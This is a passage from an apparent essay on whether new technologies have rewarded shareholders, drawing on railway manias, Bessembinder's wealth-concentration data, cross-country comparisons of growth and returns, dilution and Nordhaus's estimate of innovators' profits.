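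Electricity is even harder to fit to Perez's theory if Jovanovic and Rousseau's dates are right, because its adoption was nearly complete by the 1929 crash. Perez treats cars and mass production as a separate revolution from electricity, and the spread of car ownership after the Second World War fits her account of 1929 better. But the theory is hard to test if we can choose which technology to match to each crash, especially with only five revolutions.

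Society might gain from a sequence in which investors lose money. Morck (2021) points out that the total benefit of corporate research is several times what the company doing it earns, so companies do too little of it. A mania that pours money into a new technology may partly correct this. If so, the investors' losses pay for something useful to others, but that doesn't help an investor who is also a worker and needs the money. Perez's sequence also doesn't imply that shareholders who wait for deployment will earn good returns. Railways spread throughout Britain after 1850, but their dividends stayed low.

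### Can prices rise and crash without anyone being foolish?

Pástor and Veronesi offer a different explanation, in which investors make no systematic mistakes. Their model has a large old economy and a tiny new one that tries out a new technology. Nobody knows how much productivity would rise if everyone used the technology, and it might even fall.

While a new technology is small, its failure would hardly affect anyone's total wealth. Investors who hold shares in many companies can therefore ignore the risk, and they do not demand a higher return for it. Uncertainty about growth raises the price of the new shares because growth compounds. Suppose a firm's profits are equally likely to stay flat or grow 10% a year for twenty years. On average, they would end up 3.9 times as large, compared with 2.7 times if they were certain to grow 5% a year.

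If the early results are good, investors expect higher profits from the new firms, and prices rise. But good results also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Once it does, a disappointment would make everybody poorer at the same time, a risk that investors cannot diversify away. They demand a higher return for bearing it, which lowers the price they will pay. The better profit prospects outweigh this effect at first, but close to adoption the effect becomes stronger and prices fall, most of all for the new firms.

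The mathematics is simplest at the moment of decision, when people are only just willing to adopt. The logarithm of the new firms' price, relative to the capital in them, contains one of these two terms:

technology stays small: ½A²σ²

whole economy adopts it: ½(1 − 2γ)A²σ²

Here σ² is the remaining uncertainty about the productivity gain, γ is how strongly investors dislike risk, and A, about 18 in the main version of the model, reflects the number of years over which the gain can compound. When γ is 4, adoption changes the multiplier on A²σ² from +½ to −3½. At the model's other standard values, the new firms' shares are then worth about 80% less than if the economy had narrowly decided against the technology, although their expected profits are almost the same.

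Investors in the model never expect this fall. Only about 2% of the simulated technologies are eventually adopted, and across all the simulations investors earn the return they expected. The rise and fall appears when someone looks back at only the technologies that succeeded, as historians of technology booms usually do.

#### The railway evidence

Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on American railways between 1830 and 1861. They date large-scale adoption to about 1857, soon after the first railway bridge crossed the Mississippi, and share prices around then behaved in several ways the model predicts. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railway share prices fell 58% and other share prices fell 34%. Railway shares fell from 15.8 times their yearly dividend in 1852 to 6.5 times in 1857, a much larger drop than for other companies. The railways' beta, which measures how strongly their prices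 moved with the rest of the market, rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856, a change that ordinary over-enthusiasm would not obviously cause.

The data are limited, however. Before 1848, no month has usable returns for more than five railway shares, and the estimates of beta are imprecise. The banking panic of 1857 could also explain the fall in prices, but Pástor and Veronesi reply that prices had begun to fall some months earlier. A more general problem is that they use the fall in prices as part of their evidence for when adoption happened, though the growth of the network from 9,021 miles in 1850 to 30,626 in 1860 gives their dating some independent support.

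Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, found little evidence for the model in daily share prices from Britain's Railway Mania. The model predicts that volatility and beta should be highest when railway shares are at their lowest price, which they reached in April 1850. But Campbell later found that volatility peaked in 1845 and 1848, and that beta had already risen during the boom.

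The model also does not explain the collapse in British dividends. Established railways that were paying a dividend yielded 3.2% on average at the peak in 1845 and 3.7% at the end of 1850. If share prices had fallen only because investors demanded a much higher return, the final yield should have been much higher too. The yield rose sharply for a while in 1848, so fear may explain part of the fall in prices then, but by 1850 most of the fall was due to lower dividends.

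The internet fits the model better. The Nasdaq's beta doubled between 1997 and 2002, volatility rose on both the Nasdaq and the older exchanges, and productivity growth picked up afterwards. But the model leaves out large investment in the new technology, so it cannot explain the unused fibre. Pástor and Veronesi accept that irrationality may have played some part. The 1920s also seem to be a problem for the model. Pástor and Veronesi cite evidence that electricity raised American productivity in that decade. In their model, shares hit bottom just as productivity starts to rise, but shares actually boomed through most of the 1920s and crashed at the end.

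On this evidence, no single explanation covers every boom. Changing risk probably contributed to the falls in 1857 and 2002. In Britain in the 1840s, the main cause was that investors overestimated profits, a mistake sensible people could make. People who bought at the top lose in either case. Those who buy after the crash can expect a higher return if prices fell because investors demanded one, but may get only an ordinary return if prices fell because the profits were never coming.

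### Buyers of the new firms and holders of the whole market

The losses in the new industry were much larger than those elsewhere, but the size of the gap varied.

| Fall | New technology shares | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, August 1845 to end of 1850 | Established railways, −57% | Other large companies, −3% |
| United States, June 1853 to October 1857 | Railways, −58% | Other companies, −34% |
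| United States, from March 2000 | Technology, −82% | Whole market, −42% after inflation |

The first two rows leave out dividends, which made a large difference in Britain because other companies paid about 4% a year. Someone who put half their money into established railways and half into other large companies at the peak in 1845 would have lost only about a tenth by the end of 1850, dividends included. The American investor of 1853 had much less protection. One reason diversification can fail, according to Pástor and Veronesi's model, is that a technology about to change the whole economy makes all shares riskier.

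Whole-market investors also avoid putting too much into newly listed companies, which have been poor investments for people who buy the shares after they list. Credit Suisse's 2015 Yearbook reports Jay Ritter's study of 7,793 American companies that listed between 1980 and 2012. People who got shares at the issue price gained an average of 17.9% on the first day. Over the next three years, the shares lagged the market by an average of 18.6%. As in the Railway Mania, the early gain went to people the company or its bankers had allowed to subscribe. In Britain, between 1980 and 2014, a portfolio of companies listed for more than twenty years grew to about three times the value of a portfolio of companies listed within the past three years. These figures cover new companies of every kind, so they are only indirect evidence about new technologies.

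Investors who own the whole market can still overpay for it. *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022) uses more than a million patents to compare the market's valuation of innovations with their later worth. During bubbles, an innovation raised its owner's share price by 40% more than later results justified. It also reduced competitors' profits, yet their share prices hardly moved. The paper attributes this to disagreement among investors, who each expect a different firm to win. An index investor who buys during a bubble therefore overpays for the innovator and also for its rivals, whose share prices reflect too little of the profit they will lose.

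## Which companies produced the stock market's gains

When investors disagree about which firm will win, most turn out to be wrong, because very few companies have ever won by much. In *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (2026), Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, measured how few by following 29,754 American shares from 1926 to 2025. His earlier study, *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury bills?* (2018), used the same method on data through 2016.

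### Measuring the gains in dollars

Bessembinder defines a company's shareholder wealth creation as how much richer it made its shareholders than they would have been had they invested the same money in one-month Treasury bills, which are loans to the US government.

Suppose all of a company's shares are worth $100 million and Treasury bills pay 3% a year. In the first year the company pays $2 million in dividends and its shares rise to $108 million. Shareholders have $110 million instead of the $103 million they would have had from bills, so the company has created $7 million of wealth. In the second year it pays no dividend and its shares fall to $105 million. Shareholders would have had $111.2 million if they had put the $108 million in bills, so the company has destroyed $6.2 million. With interest, the first year's $7 million has grown to $7.2 million, which leaves about $1 million of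 wealth created over the two years.

A company can therefore destroy wealth on this measure even when its share price rises, if the rise is smaller than the return on Treasury bills. Large companies also count for much more than small ones. A return 10 percentage points above that of Treasury bills creates $100 billion at a company worth $1 trillion, but $100 million at a company worth $1 billion.

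After subtracting losses, American companies together created $91 trillion in wealth. Of the 29,081 companies, two account for a tenth of that total, 46 for half, and 1,082 (3.7%) for all of it. Another 10,802 companies also created wealth, but their gains only offset the $10.7 trillion that the remaining 17,197 destroyed. Before subtracting losses, the top 1,082 made about 90% of the gains.

With dividends reinvested, the median share lost 6.9% over its whole life on the market. Only 48% of shares made any money, 41% beat Treasury bills and 28% beat the market. But the median gives equal weight to Apple and a tiny company that failed after three years, and half of all shares stayed on the market for less than seven years. An index fund puts very little money into companies that small. Morningstar's *Unconventional wisdom* reports from the same study that a dollar invested in the whole market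 grew to $15,041 over the century, while a dollar in Treasury bills grew to $25.34.

The pattern is the same in other countries. Bessembinder studied 64,000 shares around the world and found that 57% of those outside the United States did worse than American Treasury bills over about thirty years to 2020 (summarised in W. P. Carey School of Business, *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*). The top 2.4% of companies worldwide created all of the net wealth.

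### Technology companies among the winners and the losers

The gains have become much more concentrated since the 2018 study.

| | 1926–2016 | 1926–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Net wealth created | $42.6 trillion | $91.0 trillion |
| Companies behind half of it | 89 | 46 |
| Five largest creators | Exxon Mobil, Apple, Microsoft, General Electric, IBM | Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon |
| Share of the five largest | 10% | 21% |

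Both totals are in December 2025 dollars, so the first is larger than the $35 trillion Bessembinder originally reported. Companies therefore created more wealth in the nine years after 2016 than in the previous ninety-one. Thirteen companies made half of the wealth created in those nine years, and Nvidia alone made 9%. Comparing the two periods in dollars exaggerates the change, because the market was already so large in 2017 that an ordinary percentage gain added a great many dollars. The comparison also depends on share prices at the end of 2025, when technology shares were expensive.

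Most people would call all five of today's leaders technology companies, compared with three of the five in 2016. The longer list of top wealth creators still includes Coca-Cola, General Motors and Johnson & Johnson, according to Morningstar's *Why Most Stocks Aren't Worth Owning* (2026). W. P. Carey School of Business' *Best investments over the last 100 years?* (2026) describes almost all of the best investments as technology companies, which is too strong for this longer list.

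Jeff Sommer of the New York Times, quoted in *Greed goeth before a fall*, reported in July 2026 that most of the century's biggest destroyers of wealth were also technology companies, many of them stars of the dot-com boom. WorldCom and Lucent, which carried and equipped much of the early internet, are among the worst. An earlier update, Bessembinder's *Wealth Creation in the U.S. Public Stock Markets 1926 to 2019* (2020), found that technology companies had created $9.0 trillion of the $47.4 trillion total, more than any other industry. But telecoms, energy and healthcare each accounted for a larger share of the wealth than of the number of companies. So a list of the biggest winners overstates what someone earned by buying the whole technology industry.

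Ranking shares by percentage return instead of dollars produces a very different list. The best share of the century was the tobacco company Altria, formerly Philip Morris, which returned 16.5% a year and turned one dollar into $4.4 million. Vulcan Materials, which sells sand and gravel, returned 14.0% a year and turned one dollar into about $500,000. The thirty shares with the highest total returns had a median return of only 13% a year, but they had been listed for 94 years on average. Nvidia and Alphabet have not been listed long enough to build up comparable total returns.

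### Why a few companies pull so far ahead

Chance alone would produce a few huge winners and many losers, even if every company had identical prospects. A share can lose no more than 100% of its value, but its gains have no limit, and they compound.

The 2018 study illustrates this with a share that is equally likely to rise or fall 20% in each period. After two periods, the share is up 44% if it rose twice, down 36% if it fell twice, and down 4% if it rose once and fell once, which is the most likely result. The average return is zero, but the investor loses money three times out of four.

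Over longer periods the gap between the average and the typical result becomes very wide. If the logarithm of a share's monthly return follows a normal distribution, then:

median final value = mean final value × e^(−σ²T/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm, a measure of how much the share fluctuates each month, and T is the number of months. Bessembinder simulated shares that all had an expected return of 0.5% a month, which compounds to 82% over ten years. When he set monthly fluctuations at 10%, the median share gained only 0.1%. At 20% the median share lost 85%, though the average was still 82%. Actual American shares have fluctuated by about 18% a month, and the market as a whole by about 5%.

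This process can also concentrate a whole market in a few companies, even if none of them has a monopoly, better managers or a better product. If 10,000 companies started at the same size with the same expected return, and each fluctuated independently by 10% a month, the same mathematics implies that the largest 4% would hold about 26% of the total value after ten years and 56% after thirty.

Real companies differ, and some of the winners may well have market power, but the fact that 46 companies made half the gains doesn't prove it. Showing monopoly would require other evidence, such as profit margins that stay high because competitors can't enter.

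Compounding explains less about why the typical share has done worse in recent decades. The median share's ten-year return averaged 64% in the six decades to 1985 but only 6% in the four decades since. Bessembinder attributes part of the decline to the many young, small companies that listed from the 1970s onwards. This fits the formula, in which a larger σ lowers the median without changing the mean.

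Morningstar's *Unconventional wisdom* suggests other possible reasons for the recent concentration: weaker enforcement of competition law, the ease with which software companies can grow, and the money that index funds put into the largest companies. Robin Powell, a financial journalist, notes that Bessembinder declines to predict whether the trend will continue. Bessembinder ends his paper by asking whether AI will strengthen "winner take all" outcomes or help a larger number of specialised firms succeed.

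### What the index investor received

Someone who owns a millionth of every listed company receives a millionth of all the wealth those companies create, however few of them create it. In this respect, concentration does not harm index investors, and it mainly hurts people who own shares in only a few companies. In Bessembinder's simulations, holding one randomly chosen share each month did worse than the market over ninety years in 96% of cases. Even a portfolio of twenty randomly chosen companies has only a 53% chance of including any of the top 1,082 and a 3% chance of including any of the top 46, according to *The 4% Problem* (Public Markets, 2026).

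Index investors also don't have to decide whether to keep a winner when it appears to be failing. Amazon's shares fell 95% between December 1999 and October 2001 and did not pass their old peak until October 2009, but an index fund held them throughout.

A fund that holds many companies has little of its money in a winner at first, but that small holding can still produce most of the fund's gain. Suppose a fund holds 100 companies and has $1 in each. Over twenty years, one company's shares rise to 100 times their original price, and the others rise by 50%. The fund grows from $100 to $248.50, and two thirds of the gain comes from the one winner. Without it, the fund would have grown by 50%.

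Someone who buys the same fund at the end of the twenty years puts 40% of their money into the winner, after its hundredfold rise. If the winner's shares then fall by half, the fund loses 20%, whereas the first investor would have lost 0.5% from the same fall at the start.

The American market has become more concentrated. Carlson (2026) reports in *It's a Concentrated World* that the ten largest companies make up almost 40% of the S&P 500, up from 17% in 2015. If all ten lost half their value, the index would fall by about 20%, compared with about 8.5% in 2015. Carlson adds that the index has usually returned more than average while concentration was rising. This is of little help to a new buyer, because concentration rises when the largest companies' shares do well, and nobody knows in advance when that will stop.

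In the last ten years, index investors could share in the largest gains without having owned the winners when they were small. Morningstar's *15 US Stocks That Made Investors the Most Money* finds that most of the companies on its list were already very large a decade earlier. Seven large technology companies made investors about $20.6 trillion over the period. Nvidia, an exception, listed in 1999 but joined the very largest companies only in 2020. Companies produce most of their dollar gains when they are already large and index funds own a lot of their stock, even if their percentage growth may be fastest when they are young.

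For shareholders, timing matters more than the number of winning companies. More than half of the wealth stocks created over the century, in dollars, came after 2016. A worker who retired and sold all their shares that year received none of those later gains.

### New companies and old ones

Ritter's data showed that American companies tend to lag the market after their flotation, or first sale of shares to the public, and British results are similar. Credit Suisse's 2015 Yearbook reports that 3,507 companies that floated between 2000 and 2014 gained 8.5% on the first day, weighted by size, then lagged the market by an average of 9.4% over two years. A study of 2,499 British flotations between 1975 and 2004 found that the shares lagged by 31.6% over five years.

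The Yearbook's comparison of young and old British companies also includes two groups in between, and returns were less disappointing in each older group. The historians re-sorted the shares every January to keep each company in the right age group.

| Years since listing | Value in 2014 of £1 invested in 1980 | Return a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | £20 | 8.9% |
| 4–7 | £33 | 10.5% |
| 8–20 | £49 | 11.8% |
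| More than 20 | £61 | 12.5% |

The finance professors Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter think buyers pay too much for new companies because they hope to find the next Microsoft. Their explanation fits Bessembinder's results, since a few enormous winners make it easy to forget how rare such companies are. But not all new listings do badly, and Fortune (2021) reports that technology companies and larger companies have done better after listing than others.

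An investor who owns the whole market loses little when newly listed companies lag it. If these companies make up 2% of the market and lag it by 19% over three years, they reduce the investor's total return by about 0.4 percentage points. The loss could be larger if many big companies went public at once, at high prices.

Jeremy Siegel compared the S&P 500 with a portfolio that held only the 500 companies in the index when it began in 1957, and put the proceeds from any that disappeared into the survivors. By 2003, the index's managers had added 917 companies to replace those that had merged, shrunk or failed. The original companies returned more than the updated index, with less risk. Siegel concluded that investors overpay for fast-growing companies, whose "few big winners cannot compensate for the myriad of losers".

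Siegel's comparison ended in 2003, soon after the dot-com crash, and that end date favours old companies. His portfolio would have missed the five largest wealth creators of the century Bessembinder studied, because none of them existed in 1957. Those five created more than a fifth of the century's total shareholder wealth, most of it after 2003. An investor who had followed Siegel's result since then might well have trailed the market, because technology stocks later outperformed it.

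Siegel's result may also reflect how the S&P 500 adds companies more than how new companies perform in general. The index often adds a company only once it has grown large, so an S&P 500 fund can miss years of growth and then buy at a high price. A fund that holds the whole market buys sooner, though it also buys many companies that never grow large enough to join the S&P 500.

### Growth before the public could buy

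Bessembinder's figures begin when a company's shares start trading, so they exclude everything that founders and early backers earned before then. Ford's first backers, for example, bought shares in 1903 at $100 each. By 1919 each share had become twenty, and the Ford family bought out the other shareholders for at least $12,500 a share. A $100 investment had grown to about $250,000 in sixteen years, or 63% a year, not counting dividends. At 10% a year, roughly what the whole American market returned over the century Bessembinder studied, the same growth would take 82 years.

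The public could first buy Ford shares in 1956. By then the company was worth more than $3 billion, over 30,000 times the face value of its shares in 1903, and most American families already had a car. People who bought in 1956 could still earn a normal return, but they had missed the growth that made the company famous.

Ford's early backers were also exceptionally lucky, since most other early carmakers failed. An investor with a small stake in every private carmaker would have earned far less than they did, and might have lost money without Ford. The public therefore loses less by being shut out of private companies than Ford's example suggests, though nobody has records good enough to say how much less.

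Some winners list while they are still small. Amazon was worth less than half a billion dollars when it went public in 1997, and Public Markets estimates that it had created about $2.1 trillion of wealth for shareholders by the end of 2024. SpaceX, Elon Musk's space and AI company, was already worth $2.2 trillion when it listed in June 2026, according to Sherwood News. For its first public shareholders to make 100 times their money, SpaceX would have to be worth $220 trillion, more than twice the net wealth that all American listed companies created in a century.

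## Whether faster-growing economies gave shareholders higher returns

An economy can grow faster than its shareholders' returns. For example, a company that grows very large before it lists adds to a country's output but not to the return on shares the public already owns. Economists have looked for a link between growth and returns by comparing countries over long periods. If growth alone enriched shareholders, the fastest-growing countries should have had the highest returns.

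### Growth and returns in different countries

Ritter compared average real returns on shares with average growth in output per head in 16 countries from 1900 to 2002. The correlation between the two was −0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that shares tended to return less in countries that grew faster. Shares returned 4.1% a year in Japan, which grew fastest at 2.9% a year per head, and 6.7% in South Africa, which grew slowest at 0.9%.

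*What Matters More for Emerging Markets Investors* (Hsu, Ritter and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to 21 developed markets over 1900–2019 and found a correlation of −0.31 between growth and returns, with a p-value of 0.17. If growth and returns were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 17% of the time. In 15 emerging markets over 1988–2019, the correlation was 0.19 (p = 0.50).

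These are null results, so they don't show that growth harms shareholders or give anyone a reason to sell shares ahead of a boom. The long record is still evidence against a strong positive link, because the correlation of −0.31 across 21 countries has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.65 to 0.14. For the emerging markets, the interval is about −0.36 to 0.64, so a fairly strong positive link could exist there undetected.

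The emerging-market result also depends on which Chinese shares are included. Hsu and colleagues used mainland-listed shares, which returned 4.4% a year after inflation from 1993. Foreigners could hardly buy these in the 1990s, and the Chinese shares they could buy returned less. If the data had included those shares instead, the correlation would have been slightly negative.

Using total output instead of output per head makes an even bigger difference. Hsu and colleagues mention in a footnote that returns are more closely related to total growth, partly because of South Africa, whose population rose from about 5 million to 58 million. In Bernstein and Arnott's figures for 16 countries over 1900–2000, the correlation between growth and returns is about −0.25 for output per head and about +0.3 for total output. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the sign depends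 on which measure is used, so the negative one isn't evidence that faster growth harms shareholders.

### Earnings per share did better, up to a point

Returns were more closely correlated with growth in earnings per share than with growth in output per head. Hsu and colleagues had earnings data for the 15 emerging markets over 1996–2019. In that period, the correlation with real returns was 0.54 for growth in earnings per share (p = 0.04), 0.47 for growth in dividends per share and 0.27 for growth in output per head. From 2000, China's output per head grew 8.4% a year and its earnings per share 7.9%, while its shares returned 5.5%.

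The 0.54 correlation is less impressive than it looks. Growth in earnings per share is one of the terms in the return identity, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. Hsu and colleagues recommend using growth in earnings per share to predict returns, but they compared the two over the same years, and no investor knew that growth in advance. The result also depends heavily on Argentina, where measured earnings per share fell 20% a year. Without Argentina, the correlation drops to about 0.35, which could easily be due to chance.

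Still, a shareholder owns a claim on profit per share, so it makes sense to ask why this grew more slowly than the economy.

### Two measurements of dilution

Bernstein and Arnott first applied their dilution formula to the American stock market. Between the end of 1925 and the end of 2001, total value grew 5.49 times as much as prices did. They interpret this as 5.49 shares in 2001 for every share in 1925. Spread over 76 years, the increase is

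5.49^(1/76) − 1 ≈ 2.3% a year.

Someone who owned 1% of the market in 1925 and spent all the dividends would have owned about 0.18% of it in 2001. Keeping the 1% would have required buying more shares each year, worth about 2.3% of the holding. By Ritter's figures, American dividends averaged about 4.5% of the share price over the century, so reinvesting half of them would have been roughly enough. Dilution therefore hurts people who live off their dividends more than people who are still saving.

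Their other calculation used dividends in the seven countries that escaped serious war damage: Australia, Canada, Ireland, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. From 1900 to 2000, output in these countries grew an average of 3.0% a year while real dividends per share grew 0.7%, again a gap of 2.3 percentage points.

The exact match is partly luck. For the United States alone, the dividend method gives 2.7 points. Dividends can also lag behind output for reasons other than new shares, such as companies paying out a smaller part of their profits. About half of the seven-country gap comes from population growth, since output per head grew only 1.8% a year.

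New shares may not explain the whole shortfall in dividends either, because companies can also lose shareholders' money on new equipment bought with retained profits. Ritter calculates that American companies earned just under 7% of their share price a year over the century and paid out 4.5%, so they reinvested about 2.5%. If those reinvested profits had earned an ordinary return, dividends per share should have grown about 2.5% a year after inflation, but they grew only 0.6%. Changes in the S&P 500's membership probably account for some of the difference, but Ritter also notes that money reinvested in railways, steel, cars and airlines earned poor returns.

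### Does faster technical change mean more dilution?

Bernstein and Arnott's comparison of new technology with war rests on the other nine countries in their sample, which suffered heavy damage.

| Average yearly growth, 1900–2000 | Nine war-damaged countries | Seven others |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Output per head | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Real dividends per share | −1.4% | 0.7% |
| Real return on shares | 4.0% | 6.4% |

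Shareholders did not recover when the damaged economies did. Bernstein and Arnott attribute this to the dilution that rebuilding required, and they expect rapid technical change to dilute shareholders in the same way.

The table can't establish this. Countries that lost wars also went through inflation, confiscation and political upheaval, all of which ruin shareholders even without any rebuilding. American history is a better test, but the evidence is ambiguous. By Bernstein and Arnott's measure, companies issued shares fastest in 1926–30 and next fastest in the late 1990s, during two of the great technology booms. Share prices were also very high in both periods, and companies like to sell shares when they are expensive. Companies may have needed the money for the new technology, as the argument implies, or they may simply have taken advantage of the high prices.

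The following decades fit the argument much less well. FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Corporate Equities; Liability, Transactions*, a Federal Reserve data series, records the value of the shares American nonfinancial companies sold each year, minus the value of those they bought back or retired in takeovers. Until 1983 they sold more than they retired in most years. From 1984 to 2025 they retired more than they sold in every year except 1991–93. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* puts the net amount retired at $611 billion in 2023 and $304 billion in 2025. Personal computers, the internet and smartphones all spread during those four decades, so rapid technical change can happen without heavy dilution.

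Bernstein and Arnott had dismissed buybacks as a myth, except for a few years in the late 1980s. Part of the disagreement comes from what each measure counts. When a private company lists, its entire value is added to the stock market's, but the company may raise little or no new money. Bernstein and Arnott's method would count all of SpaceX's $2.2 trillion as dilution, while the Federal Reserve's counts only what the company raised by selling new shares. As SpaceX's shares become available to trade, an index fund has to reduce the weight of its other holdings to include them, whether they are new or existing shares. The larger figure therefore matters to the fund's investors, though they receive a stake in SpaceX in exchange.

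Only net buybacks count. *The Impact of U.S. Stock Buybacks* (Haghani and White, 2025) cites an estimate that American companies would buy back $1.2 trillion of shares in 2025, or 2–3% of the market's value. The Federal Reserve's net figure for that year is only about a quarter as large, although it leaves out banks and other financial companies. Since buybacks partly replaced dividends, some of the faster growth per share was offset by a lower dividend yield.

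In *Net Buybacks and the Seven Dwarfs*, L'Her, Masmoudi and Krishnamoorthy (2018) studied 43 markets from 1997 to 2017 and found that in most of them, unlike in the United States, companies still issued more shares than they bought back. Davis (2018), in *Economic Growth = High Returns?*, reports that only 11 of the markets had net buybacks. Differences in net buybacks accounted for about 80% of the differences in return between markets, far more than economic growth did. This supports the idea that dilution weakens the link between a country's growth and its shareholders' returns. It doesn't prove that issuing shares causes low returns, because companies in a market with poor prospects may also have little spare cash for buybacks.

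In 2026 American companies went back to issuing more shares than they retired. According to Reuters' *Giant AI stock listings undercut key source of support for US stocks* (2026), net issuance reached $612.8 billion in the second quarter, apparently as an annual rate, largely because of SpaceX. Acadian's *The smart money is selling equity* gives a higher figure of $2.4 trillion over the twelve months to November, probably because the investment firm counts the full value of new listings. That equals 3.1% of the market's value, compared with Bernstein and Arnott's long-run average of 2.3%.

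One year is too short to settle the matter, and high share prices are again another possible explanation. I don't think the whole record shows that technical change always dilutes shareholders. Dilution seems to depend on how much outside money a technology needs. Software companies could fund their growth from their own profits, but railways could not, and companies building data centres increasingly can't either.

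### Few countries, many wars and prices that looked ahead

The 21 countries are not independent observations. Belgium and the Netherlands, for example, trade with each other, went through the same wars and adopted the same machines, so the second country adds less information than the first. Hsu and colleagues accept that the true p-value must therefore be higher than 0.17, and the range of plausible correlations must also be wider. Including more countries means using shorter records. Morningstar's *Economic growth* found a weak negative correlation across 41 countries, but only for 1988–2015.

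Excluding the countries that wars badly damaged does not reveal a positive link between growth and shareholder returns. Wars could have hidden one, because they wiped out shareholders in countries that then grew quickly as they rebuilt. But among the seven countries that escaped serious damage, the correlation between returns and growth per head is still slightly negative, at about −0.2 in Bernstein and Arnott's figures and −0.4 in Ritter's. Seven countries are too few to prove much.

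Another explanation, from Jeremy Siegel, is that share prices already reflected the growth investors expected. Ritter finds this less convincing over a century, because hardly any investor in 1900 can have expected, for example, that Japan's output per head would rise more than eighteenfold by 2002. He thinks it more likely that shares in fast-growing countries were expensive for much of the period, so reinvested dividends bought fewer of them. In *Negatively Correlated*, a later update, Ritter concludes that investors apparently lose more by overpaying for expected growth than they gain from unexpected growth.

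Ritter would therefore ignore growth forecasts and look at the earnings yield, which is a year's profit per share, averaged over good and bad years, divided by the share price. When Ritter wrote, the yield on American shares was about 4.5%, which was also Ritter's forecast for their long-run real return. Their real return from 2003 to 2025 was much higher, at about 8% a year, as implied by Ritter's average for 1900–2002 and the 2026 Yearbook's for 1900–2025. The earnings yield, like economic growth, is evidently not a reliable guide to returns, at least over two decades.

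### Good years and fast-growing countries

Dimson and colleagues report in the 2026 Yearbook that real returns on shares tend to be higher when economic growth is higher and inflation is lower. This doesn't contradict the null result, which is about countries' averages over many years rather than differences between good and bad years.

Share returns can rise and fall with growth within each country without being higher in countries that grow faster. Suppose one economy grows 6% in good years and 2% in bad ones, while another grows 3% in good years and shrinks 1% in bad ones. In both countries, shares return 12% in good years and lose 2% in bad ones. If good and bad years alternate, the first economy grows about three percentage points a year faster over the long run, but shareholders in both countries earn the same return.

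Real markets could behave this way because news of a recession or recovery moves prices at once, by changing the profits investors expect over the next few years and how much risk they will accept. Ritter expects most of these effects to fade, so they matter less over a century. Good years are also hard to profit from, because share prices have usually risen by the time the statistics confirm a boom. Hsu and colleagues find that high returns this year tend to come before high growth next year, while past growth does not predict returns.

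The yearly pattern is bad for workers in ordinary recessions, because shares tend to fall just when people are losing their jobs. Job losses caused by AI might instead come with fast growth, in which case shares could do well while wages fell. The yearly figures are consistent with that, but they come from a period when growth usually helped workers too.

### One technology in every country

Comparisons between countries cannot measure a benefit that every country received. If electricity had added two percentage points a year to share returns everywhere, the correlations above would be the same, because adding the same amount to every country's return leaves the differences between them unchanged. An equal loss everywhere would not change the correlations either. The null result is therefore weak evidence on whether electricity or computing was good for the world's shareholders as a group.

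Multinational companies further complicate the comparison. A Swiss company that sells worldwide can profit from growth in Asia while Switzerland grows slowly. Similarly, the country that adopts AI fastest may not be the one whose listed companies earn the profits.

Much of the growth in these studies also had little to do with invention. Hsu and colleagues cite the economist Alwyn Young, who found that East Asia grew quickly mainly because people saved a great deal and moved from farms into factories and offices. He found that technology contributed about as much there as elsewhere. Shareholders in existing companies had no special claim on the profits from those new workers and savings.

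If AI amounts to a huge supply of new workers that companies must first spend heavily to build, it could resemble East Asia's growth more than an ordinary invention. Existing shareholders would again miss the profits on any capital they did not supply. But unlike the people who left East Asian farms, AI systems earn no wages, so their owners could keep a larger share of the output. None of the countries in these studies had that kind of growth. Their average growth rates also fall in a narrow range, from 0.9% to 2.9% a year per person in Ritter's sample, which gives little guidance about an economy that grows several times as fast.

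The comparisons between countries give no good reason to move a pension into one country's shares just because AI is expected to make its economy grow faster. An investor who owns shares worldwide doesn't have to guess which country will benefit, but their returns still depend on how much of the extra output companies keep as profit.

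## How gains were divided among consumers, workers and shareholders

Companies have kept very little of the gains from new technology as extra profit. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that American innovators captured about 2.2% of the benefits of technical change between 1948 and 2001. Consumers got most of the rest through lower prices. Yet Greenwald and colleagues find that the largest cause of the rise in American share values after 1989 was a shift of income to shareholders, mainly from workers. The two results measure different things, and the second matters more to a worker who wants shares as insurance.

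Most consumers are also workers. When prices fall relative to wages, real pay rises, so a cheaper way of making something benefits the average worker even without a raise. Workers who lose their jobs to the new method also pay the lower prices, but they have less money to spend.

### From 7% at first to 2.2% over time

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, studied what he called Schumpeterian profits, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. These are the profits an innovator earns above the normal return on investment and risk. His model starts with a competitive industry, where the price of a product equals the cost of making it. An inventor then finds a cheaper method and sets a price between the new cost and the old one:

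new price = new cost + α × (old cost − new cost)

Here α is the appropriability ratio, the fraction of the saving that the inventor keeps in the first year. Suppose the invention cuts the cost of making a machine from $1,000 to $900. Nordhaus's central estimate of α is 7%, so the inventor charges $907. The inventor keeps $7 of the $100 saving and the buyer keeps $93.

The $7 shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the method and better products appear. Nordhaus assumes it shrinks at a constant rate λ of 20% a year, so after θ years the inventor keeps a fraction αe^(−λθ) of the saving.

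| Years after the invention | Inventor keeps | Buyers keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7.00 | $93.00 |
| 5 | $2.58 | $97.42 |
| 10 | $0.95 | $99.05 |
| 20 | $0.13 | $99.87 |

The saving itself lasts, because people go on knowing how to make the machine for $900. Comparing a temporary profit with a permanent saving means adding up each over all future years, with later years counting for less. Nordhaus uses a discount rate r of 10% a year and lets the economy grow at a rate g of 3%. If sales of the machine grow at the same rate, then:

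inventor's lifetime share = α × (r − g) / (r + λ − g) = 7% × 0.07 / 0.27 ≈ 1.8%

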